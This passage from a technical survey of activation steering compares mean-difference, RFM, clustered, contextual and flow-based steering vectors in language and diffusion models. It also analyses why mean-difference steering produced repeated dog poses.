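(1/2n)·Σᵢ‖F·hᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ·tr[(FᵀF + κI)^½]

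For small κ, the second term is approximately λ times the sum of the singular values of F, so it favours predictors that depend on only a few directions of the input.

They also work out every update for unlimited data, assuming that the inputs have the same variance in every direction and that the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The first update identifies the relevant directions exactly, and later updates only change their weights. With λ = 0.3 and κ = 0.04, the values Cheng and colleagues use in a simulation, every weight starts at 1. The weight of a direction with a true strength of 1 falls to 0.89, then 0.87, and settles at 0.86. For a true strength of 0.3, the weight falls to 0.55, then 0.50, and settles at 0.49. The weight of an irrelevant direction falls to 0.45 in the first update and stays there.

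Real data are limited, and every round reuses the same examples, so an early error could in principle grow. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, with n examples in d dimensions, the learned weights stay within the same multiple of √(d/n) of the ideal path in every round. In a test on a billion examples from web text, where the assumptions don't hold, the error still fell roughly as 1/√n.

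Their endpoint has a simple consequence for steering toward one concept. With a single yes-or-no label, F reduces to one weight vector w. If we centre the data and set the derivative of the objective to zero, we get

w = (C + λ′I)⁻¹c, where λ′ = λ/√(‖w‖² + κ)

Here C is the total covariance and c is the covariance of the activation with the label, which equals p(1 − p)·δ. This is ordinary ridge regression with a different penalty. The vector w points along the Fisher discriminant when λ′ is close to zero and along the mean difference when λ′ is very large. For one concept, a ridge probe with the right penalty can therefore find any direction that a linear RFM finds at convergence. Any further advantage has to come from the nonlinear kernel or from stopping early. The exact path doesn't help to choose between the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant, because the two coincide when the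 inputs vary equally in every direction. Cheng and colleagues leave unequal variances and nonlinear predictors as open problems.

### RFMs in language models

Beaglehole and colleagues collect prompts with and without a concept and record the activation at the last token of each prompt, at every layer. The prompts needn't come in matched pairs. For instance, to separate Isaac Newton from Cam Newton, an American football player, they took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and asked the model whether each was about Isaac. They train one RFM per layer and scale its top eigenvector to length one. During generation they add these vectors at all blocks at once, for every token:

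h′ = h + a·v_layer

They apply the same strength a at every layer, and chose it from values between 0.4 and 0.8 for programming tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 4 and 9 in Gemma-2-9B. Im and Li, by contrast, steered at a single layer.

Beaglehole and colleagues steered the two models toward other human languages, JavaScript, poetic and Shakespearean English, and particular sciences. They also trained an RFM to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, which gave a vector that moved newly written reviews smoothly from bad through lukewarm to good. They present this use of graded labels as an advantage over the mean difference, which needs two classes. But they didn't compare their vector with the covariance between the activation and the rating, which is a natural extension of the mean difference to graded labels.

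In their most direct test of steering directions, Beaglehole and colleagues asked each model to rewrite a Python program, without naming another language, while they steered it toward JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. RFM did best overall, followed by linear and logistic regression, and all three beat the mean difference. Steering with the top principal component of the differences produced no valid translation. The researchers also ran 15 of the programs that had received full marks. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the last one did so after they deleted a stray bracket. When they steered toward Mandarin, German and Spanish, all the methods worked and got similar ratings.

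The JavaScript result conflicts with Im and Li's multiple-choice results, in which the mean difference performed best on every behaviour. Vector length may explain part of the conflict. Im and Li's classifier vector was much shorter than their mean difference, and they capped its multiplier, while Beaglehole and colleagues gave all vectors length one and then tuned the strength. Beaglehole and colleagues' experiment is therefore a better comparison of directions alone. But the two experiments also differ in task and number of layers, and the learned direction's advantage appeared in programming languages but not in human languages.

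The Newton prompts give some idea of how the directions differ. When Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama toward Cam Newton and asked what Newton was known for, the model described a football career with the RFM vector. With the principal component, it called him a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers, and with linear regression it credited him with inventing baseball. When they steered from Cam Newton to the scientist, linear regression also worked, and the RFM answer gave the wrong year of birth. These are a few chosen examples, and they don't include the mean difference.

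If RFMs find better directions because they are better predictors, they should also be better at detection. The table gives the percentage of activations from Llama-3.1-8B classified correctly, first with the best single layer and then with a second predictor that combines all layers.

| Dataset | RFM, one layer | Linear regression, one layer | Logistic regression, one layer | RFM, all layers | Linear regression, all layers | Logistic regression, all layers |
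|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| HaluEval, general subset | 82.0 | 78.6 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| FAVA | 63.9 | 62.6 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 66.1 | 61.4 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 63.7 | 66.7 |

HaluEval and FAVA test whether a detector can recognise text that a model has made up. On HaluEval, both linear methods beat the RFM with one layer, and the RFM led logistic regression by only 0.3 points with all layers. The RFM's clearest success with one layer was on the general subset, where Beaglehole and colleagues reused directions learned from question answering. This suggests that the RFM directions transferred better to new material, although linear regression caught up when it used all layers.

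HaluEval-Wild contains questions likely to make a model invent things, which the detector must sort into six categories. The test set has only 50 questions, so the RFM's lead of 1.6 points over linear regression amounts to less than one question. In a test on toxic messages, the single-layer RFM did worse than both linear methods. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.57, compared with 0.65 for linear regression and 0.61 for logistic regression.

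These figures are from an early version of the work. In February 2026, the group published a larger study in *Science* that steered models toward 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and places. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English, and steering improved translation from Python to C++. Finding and applying the vectors for a concept took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training examples. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the group couldn't test closed models such as Claude. RFM steering worked across a wide range of concepts, but showing that the mean difference would have done worse requires a comparison on the same concepts.

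Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that directions learned by classification can steer a model at all. A classifier can tell English from Chinese by the characters alone, so it doesn't need to learn anything about translation. They draw two long, parallel clouds of points for which the vector that moves one cloud onto the other is very different from the direction that best separates them. They consider it a fundamental open question why directions that detect a concept so often also steer toward it in real networks.

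### RFMs in diffusion models

To carry the method over to images, Wang and colleagues take labelled photographs, add a little noise, run each through the network once, and learn from the resulting activations. For ImageNet the noise level is about 0.59, so the photograph still dominates the mixture. Recording activations while the model generates images would require generating and labelling many examples of each target, which takes a lot of work when the model rarely produces that target by itself.

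They train one RFM for each target class, labeling its images +1 and all others −1. They then reshape the top eigenvector into the activation's 8 × 8 grid. Preparing four ImageNet classes took about 25 minutes on one A100, including computing the statistics for a separate correction at high noise levels.

At each steered step, the sampler runs the network twice. The first run is normal. In the second, the program changes the activation H at the chosen block:

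H′ = H + a·‖H‖·V

V is the steering vector, with length one over the whole grid, and ‖H‖ is the length of the whole activation. Sadeghi and Becker scale their steering vector in the same way. For the dog breed, Wang and colleagues set a = 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation.

The two runs give two estimates of the clean image, and Wang and colleagues amplify the difference between them:

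x̂₀ = x̂₀,normal + s·(x̂₀,steered − x̂₀,normal)

With s = 1, this is the steered estimate. They used s = 8 for the dog breed and between 4 and 12 for the other ImageNet classes. If the normal estimate of a pixel's brightness is 0.40 and the steered estimate is 0.45, then s = 8 gives 0.80. The step resembles classifier-free guidance, a common technique for models trained with labels or captions. That technique compares a prediction made with the label to one made without it and extrapolates along the difference. Here the activation edit replaces the label, so the model doesn't need to have seen any labels in training.

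Steering success depends heavily on the choice of block. On CIFAR-10, steering produced the target class 97.9% of the time at the last block before the network's narrowest point, and 95.4% at a later block with the same 8 × 8 grid. At the narrowest point, where the grid is only 4 × 4, steering produced the target class 47.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a grid this small leaves less room for spatial detail. The network also has connections that carry earlier activations around the narrowest point, and these can dilute an edit made there.

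They also tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which already takes text prompts, to control background blur. Captions seldom mention blur, but it is easy to show by example. They learned a direction from about 600 photographs with a blurred background and 600 with a sharp one, then generated 100 images with steering and 100 without. Steering reduced background sharpness by 27.6%, and the main subject often stayed recognisable. They didn't try the mean difference on this task.

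The scaling and amplification would work with any vector of length one, so a good result from the whole procedure isn't by itself evidence for RFM directions. That evidence has to come from comparing RFM directions with other vectors. Wang and colleagues report one such comparison for the kuvasz, a large white dog breed, in which steering with the RFM direction hit the target about five times as often as steering with the mean difference.

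## The case against any single fixed direction

The mean difference and the RFM direction are calculated differently, but both methods add the same vector to every input's activations. A third group of researchers objects to this, arguing that the right vector differs from input to input, so a single one moves some activations too far, others not far enough, and many partly in the wrong direction.

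Im and Li's paired responses let us write this down. Input i needs the change Δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. If v has length one and we add a·v, the squared error is

‖Δᵢ − a·v‖² = (vᵀΔᵢ − a)² + ‖Δᵢ − (vᵀΔᵢ)·v‖²

The term (vᵀΔᵢ − a)² is the error in strength, which we could remove by choosing a separate a for each input. The rest of the error comes from the direction, and changing the strength doesn't remove it.

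### When the individual differences disagree

Joschka Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures how closely the individual Δᵢ agree. Braun used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes, such as whether it prefers ten dollars now to a hundred dollars in a week. For each dataset, he computed the mean difference from 250 pairs at one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then added it while the model answered 500 new questions. The vectors raised the preference for the target answer on average, but lowered it on about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

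Agreement here is the average cosine between each Δᵢ and the mean difference. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) first reported in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that datasets with higher agreement showed larger steering effects and fewer answers moving the wrong way. In the six datasets hardest to steer, many differences were nearly at right angles to their dataset's mean difference.

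Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same relation in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability by how fast the preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. Its correlation with agreement was between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model. Across all models it was 0.65 after controlling for the dataset and 0.68 after controlling for the layer. A ratio that compares the length of the mean difference with the spread inside the classes,

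‖δ‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

predicted steerability slightly better, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.82.

In Braun's most steerable datasets, the individual differences Δ were about twice as long as their mean δ, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long, because opposing components cancel in the average. Im and Li proved that δ is the best single vector in squared error. Even this vector leaves an error of E‖Δ‖² − ‖δ‖², so it removes the fraction ‖δ‖²/E‖Δ‖² of the original error. That fraction is at most about a quarter in the most steerable datasets and less than a sixteenth in the least steerable.

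Yet steering worked fairly well in those best datasets, so much of each individual difference may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour adds v to each difference Δᵢ, and the answer letter adds u when the target is A and subtracts u when it is B. If A and B are the target equally often, the average difference is exactly v. If u is also at right angles to v and √3 times as long, every Δᵢ is twice as long as v and lies 60° away from it, but v is still the right direction to steer in for every question.

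Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from one true concept direction plus random other features. The mean difference tended to match the true direction more closely when agreement was higher (rank correlation 0.90). Low agreement in these data comes from a noisy estimate of one shared direction, and no input needs a direction of its own.

Braun also tried to raise agreement by putting instructions or worked examples before the questions that produced the vectors. With some of these prompts, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. But steering became no more reliable, and across seven kinds of prompt, 29% to 43% of answers still moved the wrong way. Higher agreement therefore doesn't improve steering by itself. Part of the correlation between agreement and effect size may come from vector length, because Braun added each mean difference at its full length, and differences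 that cancel leave a short vector. Length is less likely to explain the answers that moved the wrong way.

### IDEEA: several averages instead of one

If one average is too coarse, we can compute several. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, do this separately for selected attention heads, the components that Li and colleagues steered toward truthful answers. For each head, the algorithm has three steps:

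1. K-means clustering divides the positive activations into n groups and the negative activations into n groups, with n between 2 and 6. Each group has its own centroid.
2. The program pairs every negative cluster with one positive cluster and draws an arrow from the negative centroid to the positive one. Six clusters allow 720 pairings, and the program keeps the one whose arrows have the highest average cosine with each other.
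3. At each token, the program picks one arrow. The "nearest-cluster" version finds the centroid closest to the current activation and uses the arrow attached to it. The "min-perp" version uses the arrow with the smallest component at right angles to the activation, which changes the activation's direction as little as possible.

Suppose the negative clusters lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the positive clusters at (3, 4) and (7, 4). Pairing each negative cluster with the nearer positive one gives the arrows (3, 4) and (−3, 4), whose cosine is 0.28. The other pairing gives (7, 4) and (−7, 4), whose cosine is −0.51, so the program keeps the nearer pairs. If the clusters are equally large, the ordinary mean difference is (0, 4). Adding it moves both negative clusters up by the right amount but leaves each 3 units to the side of its target.

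Wang, Li and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA with six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The score was again the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. It averaged 0.60 without steering, 0.66 with one mean difference per head and 0.75 with min-perp. They report average relative gains of 34.2% for min-perp, 28.5% for nearest-cluster and 16.2% for the single mean difference. Much of the 34.2% comes from the smallest model, whose score doubled from 0.28 to 0.57.

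A single mean difference per head scored slightly higher than min-perp on two of the six models, but nearest-cluster scored higher still on both. SEA, which had an average gain of 17.4%, was the best method on two other models. It replaces each activation with fixed projections of it instead of adding a vector, so a fixed operation can still perform best.

Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that truthful answers come in several kinds, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single direction can push a model into whichever kind it produces most easily. In Llama 2, adding one mean difference per head raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, while min-perp lowered it to 15%. But adding a single mean difference to a whole layer lowered it to 17%, so using one direction doesn't necessarily lead to uninformative answers.

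The advantage was less consistent on other tasks, which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In steering left-leaning statements toward the right, min-perp succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 46% for the whole-layer mean difference. On prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, 85% of answers were safe with nearest-cluster, compared with 79% for both min-perp and the single mean difference per head. In a game about dividing money, nearest-cluster had a larger average gain than the single mean difference, while min-perp had a smaller one.

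IDEEA's steering directions are still differences between centroids, so its gains are evidence against using one average for every input, but not against averaging itself. Averages over smaller, more uniform groups may work well. Wang, Li and colleagues did not include RFM directions in the comparison.

### Contextual steering: one direction, varying strength

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a single direction at each layer and compute the strength from the activation:

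h′ = h + (cᵀh + b)·v

The sensing vector is c together with the constant b. If c is zero, the steering strength is the same for every input. If c = −v, the edit sets the component of h along v to b, so it doesn't change an activation that already has enough of the concept and reduces the concept in one that has too much. Training can also find other rules for setting the strength.

The direction v comes from at most 200 labelled prompts per task. To learn c and b, Hsu and colleagues freeze the language model, set both to zero, and adjust them at every layer to make ten example answers more probable. The learned c and b let the steering strength change within one text. In one demonstration, they made one field of a structured document more positive and another more negative, while the model copied a third field unchanged.

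They tried three sources for v on 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and positive sentiment, without naming the task in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The fixed version uses one strength for all layers, chosen separately for each task by a search.

| Source of direction | Strength | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Average |
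|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Fixed | 46.8 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 66.6 |
| Logistic probe | Fixed | 55.1 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 68.0 |
| RFM | Fixed | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 66.2 |
| Mean difference | Contextual | 58.6 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 87.2 | 76.4 |
| Logistic probe | Contextual | 58.9 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 76.1 |
| RFM | Contextual | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 79.3 |

With a fixed strength, the source of the direction made little difference on average. The mean difference beat RFM on three of the four models, even though the inventors of RFMs took part in the study. Each figure rests on 550 test answers, so the sampling error is about two points. With contextual strength, RFM beat the mean difference on all four models, by 0.3 to 6.1 points. Changing how the strength was set had a larger effect than changing the direction, adding 8 to 13 points on average.

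With RFM directions, contextual strength added 34 points on step-by-step arithmetic and 22 on translation, but only 1.5 on positive sentiment. It was slightly worse than a fixed strength on refusing toxic requests and on pompous vocabulary. Tone and refusal are common test cases in steering research, so that research may make fixed vectors look better than they would on harder tasks.

Some of the improvement may not come from adapting to the input, because the contextual version also gives each layer its own strength and learns from whole example answers. Hsu and colleagues found that even random directions reached an average of 62% with contextual strength, compared with 29% at a fixed strength. That is close to the 66% of a fixed RFM direction. Since a random direction has no particular connection to the concept, the sensing vectors must be learning a good deal about the task. Adapting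 to the input doesn't always help, since a rival method called DSAS, which uses a probe to decide how strongly to apply a steering vector, did about as well as a fixed strength.

### Flow-based steering: a path instead of a vector

In *FLAS*, short for flow-based activation steering, a small network computes the push from the current activation and a written description of the concept. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Beyond Steering Vector*. The network defines a velocity field u(h, t, c), which gives the direction and speed at which an activation h should move at time t toward concept c. The program follows this field in N short steps over a total time T:

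hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N)·u(hₖ, kT/N, c)

If u is the same vector everywhere, the N steps add up to T·u, which is ordinary steering with strength T. If u varies, each token's activation can follow its own curved path. Jin and colleagues normally use three steps. They train the network on example answers for about 16,000 concepts, so a new concept needs only a description.

The AxBench benchmark uses a language model to grade each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade pulls it down sharply. On concepts absent from training, flow steering scored 1.015 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 0.762 for asking for the concept in the prompt. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091.

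On concepts from the training set, flow steering scored 1.025 and 1.185 in the two models, while the mean difference scored 0.178 and 0.322. The gap comes from the training as well as the shape of the edit. HyperSteer, which trains a network to compute a single displacement from the concept and the prompt, scored 0.742 and 1.091. In the larger model, one well-trained displacement per prompt closed most of the gap.

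Changing the number of steps is a more direct test. With one step, the flow method's score on new concepts in the smaller model fell from 1.015 to 0.837, although the push still depended on the activation. Jin and colleagues also examined a ten-step version. At longer flow times, the late steps pointed in similar directions, with cosines above 0.7, but their cosines with the early steps were below 0.25. The total pushes at different tokens had an average cosine of only 0.294. These figures describe the paths this network learned, and other paths might work equally well.

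### How much do input-specific edits differ?

In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much the edits vary. Their method, HEST, steers a model while it solves mathematics problems, but only at tokens where its next-token prediction is uncertain, typically 1% to 3% of a solution. A probe maps each activation to a point in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits branching structures, and learns to separate confident states from uncertain ones. HEST moves the point a fixed distance toward the confident side, then finds a change to the activation that produces this move. Because the probe is nonlinear, this change differs from state to state.

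Zhang and colleagues compared the edits at 400 unsure states from 58 problems. The median cosine between pairs of edits was 0.21, and the median cosine between the average edit and the individual edits was 0.47, an angle of about 62°. The first 32 principal components accounted for half of the variance.

If many unit vectors all have cosine ρ with each other, their average has length √ρ and cosine √ρ with each of them. For the edits, ρ = 0.21, which gives a cosine of 0.46 with the average, almost exactly the measured value. Random directions in so large a space would have cosines near zero, so the edits do share a common component, but most of each edit lies outside it.

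These cosines measure how much HEST varies its edits, which may be more than necessary. To test whether the variation helps, Zhang and colleagues kept the same rule for choosing tokens and the same typical edit size, but replaced the direction with the mean difference between confident and unsure states. Across six combinations of model and dataset, this fixed direction lowered accuracy by an average of 0.22 points, while HEST raised it by 0.64 points. Varying the edits was not enough on its own, because a version with a flat, Euclidean probe also varied them from state to state and lowered accuracy by 0.21 points.

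### What a fixed vector still offers

Defenders of fixed vectors can first point out that they need little data and computation. In most of Braun's datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the one computed from 500. Adding the vector at every token only changes a constant in the network. Flow steering trains 97.6 million parameters for the smaller Gemma model and 255 million for the larger one, needs a separate network for each base model, and runs extra computation during generation. IDEEA needs little training, but its search tries five cluster counts in addition to the usual settings. Contextual steering, however, was faster to tune than a fixed vector on Llama-3.1-8B, where learning the sensing vectors took about 3 minutes per task and searching for a fixed strength took 65 minutes.

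A fixed direction is also easier to inspect, because we can test what it detects before adding it. In Hsu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, RFM directions detected the target concepts with 95% accuracy on average across layers. Directions learned by LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had 72% accuracy, not far above the 67% for random directions. Contextual steering keeps this advantage because its direction stays fixed, while a flow has no single direction to test.

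A fixed vector is sometimes enough, as it was for sentiment and refusal. On dog breeds, the mean difference did much worse than RFM, but both methods used a fixed vector, so that can't explain the gap. Input-specific vectors might have done better than either method, and the best direction may also change between sampling steps.

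## Why mean-difference steering produced the same dog pose again and again

The evidence for repeated poses comes from one comparison. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, so it had no built-in way to choose a breed. They steered it toward ImageNet class 222, the kuvasz, once with the RFM direction and once with the class centroid minus the average over all images, which points in the same direction as the mean difference. A separate classifier then assigned each generated image to one of 1,000 classes.

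| | Mean difference | RFM direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (kuvasz as the top label) | 6.2% | 30.5% |
| Label confidence | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Poses in the sample grid | Many similar standing profiles | Visibly more varied |

Label confidence is presumably the average probability that the classifier gave to the kuvasz. Wang and colleagues evaluated their method on 256 pictures per ImageNet class. If they used 256 for the mean difference too, 16 of those pictures counted as kuvaszes, compared with 78 for the RFM direction, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The mean difference still had some effect, since an unsteered model that drew all 1,000 classes equally often would produce a kuvasz only 0.1% of the time.

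Most of the RFM direction's errors were near misses. The classifier labelled 20.7% of its pictures as malamutes, 10.9% as Great Pyrenees and 9.0% as Eskimo dogs, which are all large and light-coloured. The kuvasz was among the five most likely labels for 74.2% of the pictures. Wang and colleagues give no such breakdown for the mean difference, but many of its errors may also be pale dogs of other breeds.

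The evidence on pose is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Many of the dogs in the mean-difference grid stand in profile, while the poses in the RFM grid vary more. But this is a judgement by eye, and Wang and colleagues report neither a count of poses nor a recall score for the two sets. They also compared the vectors on only one class, the hardest of their four ImageNet targets. The RFM method hit the other three between 83% and 98% of the time, and the mean difference might also have done better on those than on the hardest one.

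The two runs may also have differed in more than the steering vector. The RFM accuracy of 30.5% comes from Wang and colleagues' full method, which includes a second correction called noise alignment. For the kuvasz, this correction acts directly on the pixels at noise levels of 2 and above. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the mean-difference run included it. Noise alignment probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because on its own it produced a kuvasz only 2.7% of the time in their test on a different, transformer-based model.

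### Two versions of the explanation

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, describes the mean-difference pictures as collapsing to a fixed pose template and suggests two causes: averaging over a class removes the variation within it, and the averaged direction generalises poorly during generation. The second cause is a separate question about how activations change from step to step.

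The June 2026 revision reports the same scores but drops both causes. It describes only the pictures shown, which "share a narrow standing-dog profile", and calls the RFM poses more varied "in this grid". In place of the causes, it refers to its analysis of Gaussian classes, in which the learned direction accounts for how activations vary within a class.

The revision is more careful, since a grid of pictures can show that a pose repeats but not why. Still, most readers would think of the first suggested cause, and we can test it with a little algebra.

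### A constant push keeps the spread

Suppose that two runs start from different noise and reach the activations h_a and h_b at the steered block. Adding the same vector v to both leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(h_a + v) − (h_b + v) = h_a − h_b

Adding v to every activation in a set moves their average by v. Each activation keeps its position relative to the average, so the covariance stays the same. If one dog was about to sit and another to stand, the differences between their activations remain after the edit.

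Wang and colleagues' push isn't quite constant, because they scale it to the length of each activation. With a steering strength a and a direction V of length one, the difference between the two runs becomes

h_a − h_b + a·(‖h_a‖ − ‖h_b‖)·V

The extra term lies entirely along V. In every direction at right angles to V, the spread is exactly what it was before.

None of this depends on where V comes from. Averaging removed the differences between individual kuvasz photographs from the mean-difference vector, but the RFM direction is also a single vector and doesn't contain those differences either. In both runs, the variety has to come from the starting noise. So averaging away the differences can't by itself explain why only the mean-difference vector gave repeated poses.

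Averages can remove spread when they replace an activation instead of adding to it. If we moved each activation a fraction k of the way to the class centroid μ₁,

h′ = (1 − k)·h + k·μ₁

all the differences between runs would shrink by the factor 1 − k, and at k = 1 every run would have the same activation at that block. Steering with the mean difference is a different operation, although the two can become similar when the push is large and the network then rescales the result.

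The noise-alignment correction gives another reason to doubt that averages always cause repetition. It makes two simple estimates of the clean picture, one built around the average kuvasz photograph and one around the average of all photographs, and pushes the picture along the difference between them. As the noise level rises, both estimates depend less on the current picture, and the correction approaches the difference between the two average photographs. So the run with the more varied poses also used a class average, though in pixels rather than activations.

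### How a typical pose gets into the vector

Averaging can leave a typical pose in the steering vector if kuvaszes stand in profile more often than the subjects of other photographs, though it can't remove variety from the activations.

A two-dimensional example shows how large this effect can be. Let the first coordinate describe pose and the second describe breed. Pose varies a lot within each class, with a variance of 9, while breed varies little, with a variance of 0.25. The class centres differ by

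δ = (1.5, 0.5)

Compared with the spread, the classes differ more in breed. The gap in pose is half a standard deviation and the gap in breed is a full one. But the mean difference ignores the spread, and in raw units the pose gap is three times the breed gap. Scaled to length one, the mean difference is

δ/‖δ‖ = (0.95, 0.32)

The Fisher discriminant divides each gap by its variance, which gives (1.5/9, 0.5/0.25) = (0.17, 2). Scaled to length one, it is

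(0.08, 1.00)

Steering along the mean difference therefore mostly changes the pose, while steering the same distance along the Fisher discriminant changes almost only the breed.

This explanation fits the dog pictures well and, unlike the explanation by lost variation, distinguishes between the two vectors. But it assumes that the RFM direction resembles the Fisher discriminant, as it would for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, and that kuvasz photographs tend to show the dog standing in profile. Wang and colleagues don't report the poses in their training photographs or how much of each vector affects pose.

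The example explains the repeated pose better than it explains the low accuracy, since a long enough push along its mean difference would move the breed coordinate as far as we like. But real activations have many more coordinates, and most of what separates kuvasz photographs from the average ImageNet photograph may have little to do with the breed. A photograph of almost any large dog shows fur, a muzzle and often grass. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so a push along these common features could produce a convincing dog of the wrong breed. This is an inference, but it would explain both faults in the same way, because most of the vector's length would come from features other than the breed.

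### What an average inside a diffusion model looks like

Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn (2026) found in *Diffusion Mental Averages* that the average of many activations can contain a definite picture, not just the blur one might expect if all the poses cancelled out. They wanted a diffusion model to draw its own average of a concept, such as a dog, a firefighter or freedom.

Their method starts 1,000 runs from different noise with the same text prompt. At each step, it goes through three operations:

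1. The program records the activation of every run near the narrowest point of the network and averages them.
2. It adjusts the noisy image in each run, in 300 small corrections, to bring that run's activation closer to the average.
3. Each run takes an ordinary denoising step, and the program computes a new average from the results.

The program does this for about the first half of the 20 steps, then lets the runs finish normally. They end in almost the same sharp picture. For animals, the average distance between final pictures was 0.021 on DreamSim, a measure of how different two images look to people. Two competing methods that also aim at a single typical picture had distances of 0.191 and 0.224.

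The runs match in their large features first. With five corrections per step instead of 300, they already shared a layout and composition, but colours and fine details, such as the veins of a leaf, needed more corrections. The result also follows the most common version of a concept, and Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues note that this version suppresses the rarer ones. The average fan is always an electric fan, although the model draws other kinds too, and the average picture of freedom shows the Statue of Liberty.

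These results make it plausible that a kuvasz centroid contains a common pose. They don't show that adding the centroid's difference from the overall average would produce that pose every time, because the method behind them is designed to remove the variation between runs, and steering doesn't remove it.

Three of their control experiments show how hard it is to make the pictures alike. In the first, Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues removed all variation at one block by replacing each run's activation with the average, but left the noisy images unchanged. The pictures still differed, even when they did this at many steps. They attribute this to the network's skip connections, which carry information from each run around the edited block. Adding a vector, as steering does, doesn't remove any of the variation at the block.

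In the second experiment, they aligned the runs at only one step, and the pictures stayed inconsistent whichever step they chose. In the third, they used averages computed in advance from 1,000 separate, complete runs as targets. The pictures had artefacts and became more corrupted as the alignment continued into later steps. Targets worked only when the program recomputed them from the current runs as those runs converged.

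Wang and colleagues also compute their vector in advance and use it at every steered step, so on this evidence we might have expected broken pictures more than identical poses. But they edit the block just before the narrowest point, so the change also enters one of the skip connections, and they amplify its effect on the picture. These differences could give a single vector more influence over the final image than a plain replacement had.

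### From a shared push to a shared pose

Adding the mean difference may push every picture toward standing, but it doesn't change how spread out the activations are. For the poses to become alike, a later step must turn different activations into similar pictures. Wang and colleagues did not test how this happens, so the mechanisms below are inferences from their settings and related work.

The simplest possible explanation is that the later layers apply a threshold to the pose. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that they draw a standing dog whenever the pose coordinate is above zero and a sitting dog otherwise. Before steering, the coordinate is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, so half the dogs stand. A push of length 3 along the mean difference raises the coordinate by 2.85, and 83% of the dogs stand. With a push of length 6, 97% stand. With the same pushes along the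 Fisher discriminant, 53% and 57% stand.

The variance of the pose coordinate is still 9 in all these cases, but nearly all the activations are now on the same side of the threshold. A constant push can therefore keep the spread in the activations and still remove it from the pictures.

Applying the vector at many steps makes such a push easier to reach. For the kuvasz, Wang and colleagues applied it at every noise level below 80, which covers about 93 of the 100 steps with their noise schedule and evenly spaced steps. A total push of 6 would need only about 0.065 per step if the pushes added up. They may not, because the network makes a new estimate at every step and can either correct an unlikely change or build on it. For example, once a picture has begun to look like a standing dog, the network may be more likely to continue drawing one.

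The timing also matters, because diffusion models set the overall layout of a picture early, while the noise level is high, and fill in the details later. A vector applied from noise level 80 downward acts while much of the layout is not yet set.

### A vector with a layout

The steering vector can also specify where things appear in the image, because it has separate numbers for each of the 8 × 8 positions in the activation grid. The top-left part of the centroid is the average of the network's activations for the top left of each kuvasz photograph, and so on for the other 63 positions.

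In a picture 256 pixels wide, each position corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, although its activation also depends on the surrounding pixels. If the dogs' bodies are usually in the middle of the photographs and their legs are below, the mean difference will contain body-like features in the middle and leg-like features below. Adding it pushes every picture toward that same arrangement.

The vectors in CASteer can't do this because they have the same direction at every position. They can push toward a dog without determining where its legs should be. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues worked near the narrowest point of the network for a related reason. They wanted activations that depend little on position, since averaging detailed spatial features can cause the same blurring as averaging pixels.

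The RFM direction also has a grid, so it could encode a layout. But if the position of the legs varies widely among kuvaszes and among other animals, the RFM direction would give it less weight than the mean difference does. Testing position-averaged vectors would separate the effect of layout from that of other features, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

### The size of the edit

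Wang and colleagues set the steering strength for the kuvasz to 1, which makes the added vector as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, their sum is √2 times as long as the original activation. If later layers shrink the sum back to the activation's length, they multiply everything by 1/√2, which leaves the activation's part of the sum at about 71% of its original length. The differences between runs shrink by the same factor, at least for activations of equal length.

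More generally, if c is the cosine between the activation and the steering direction, rescaling leaves the fraction

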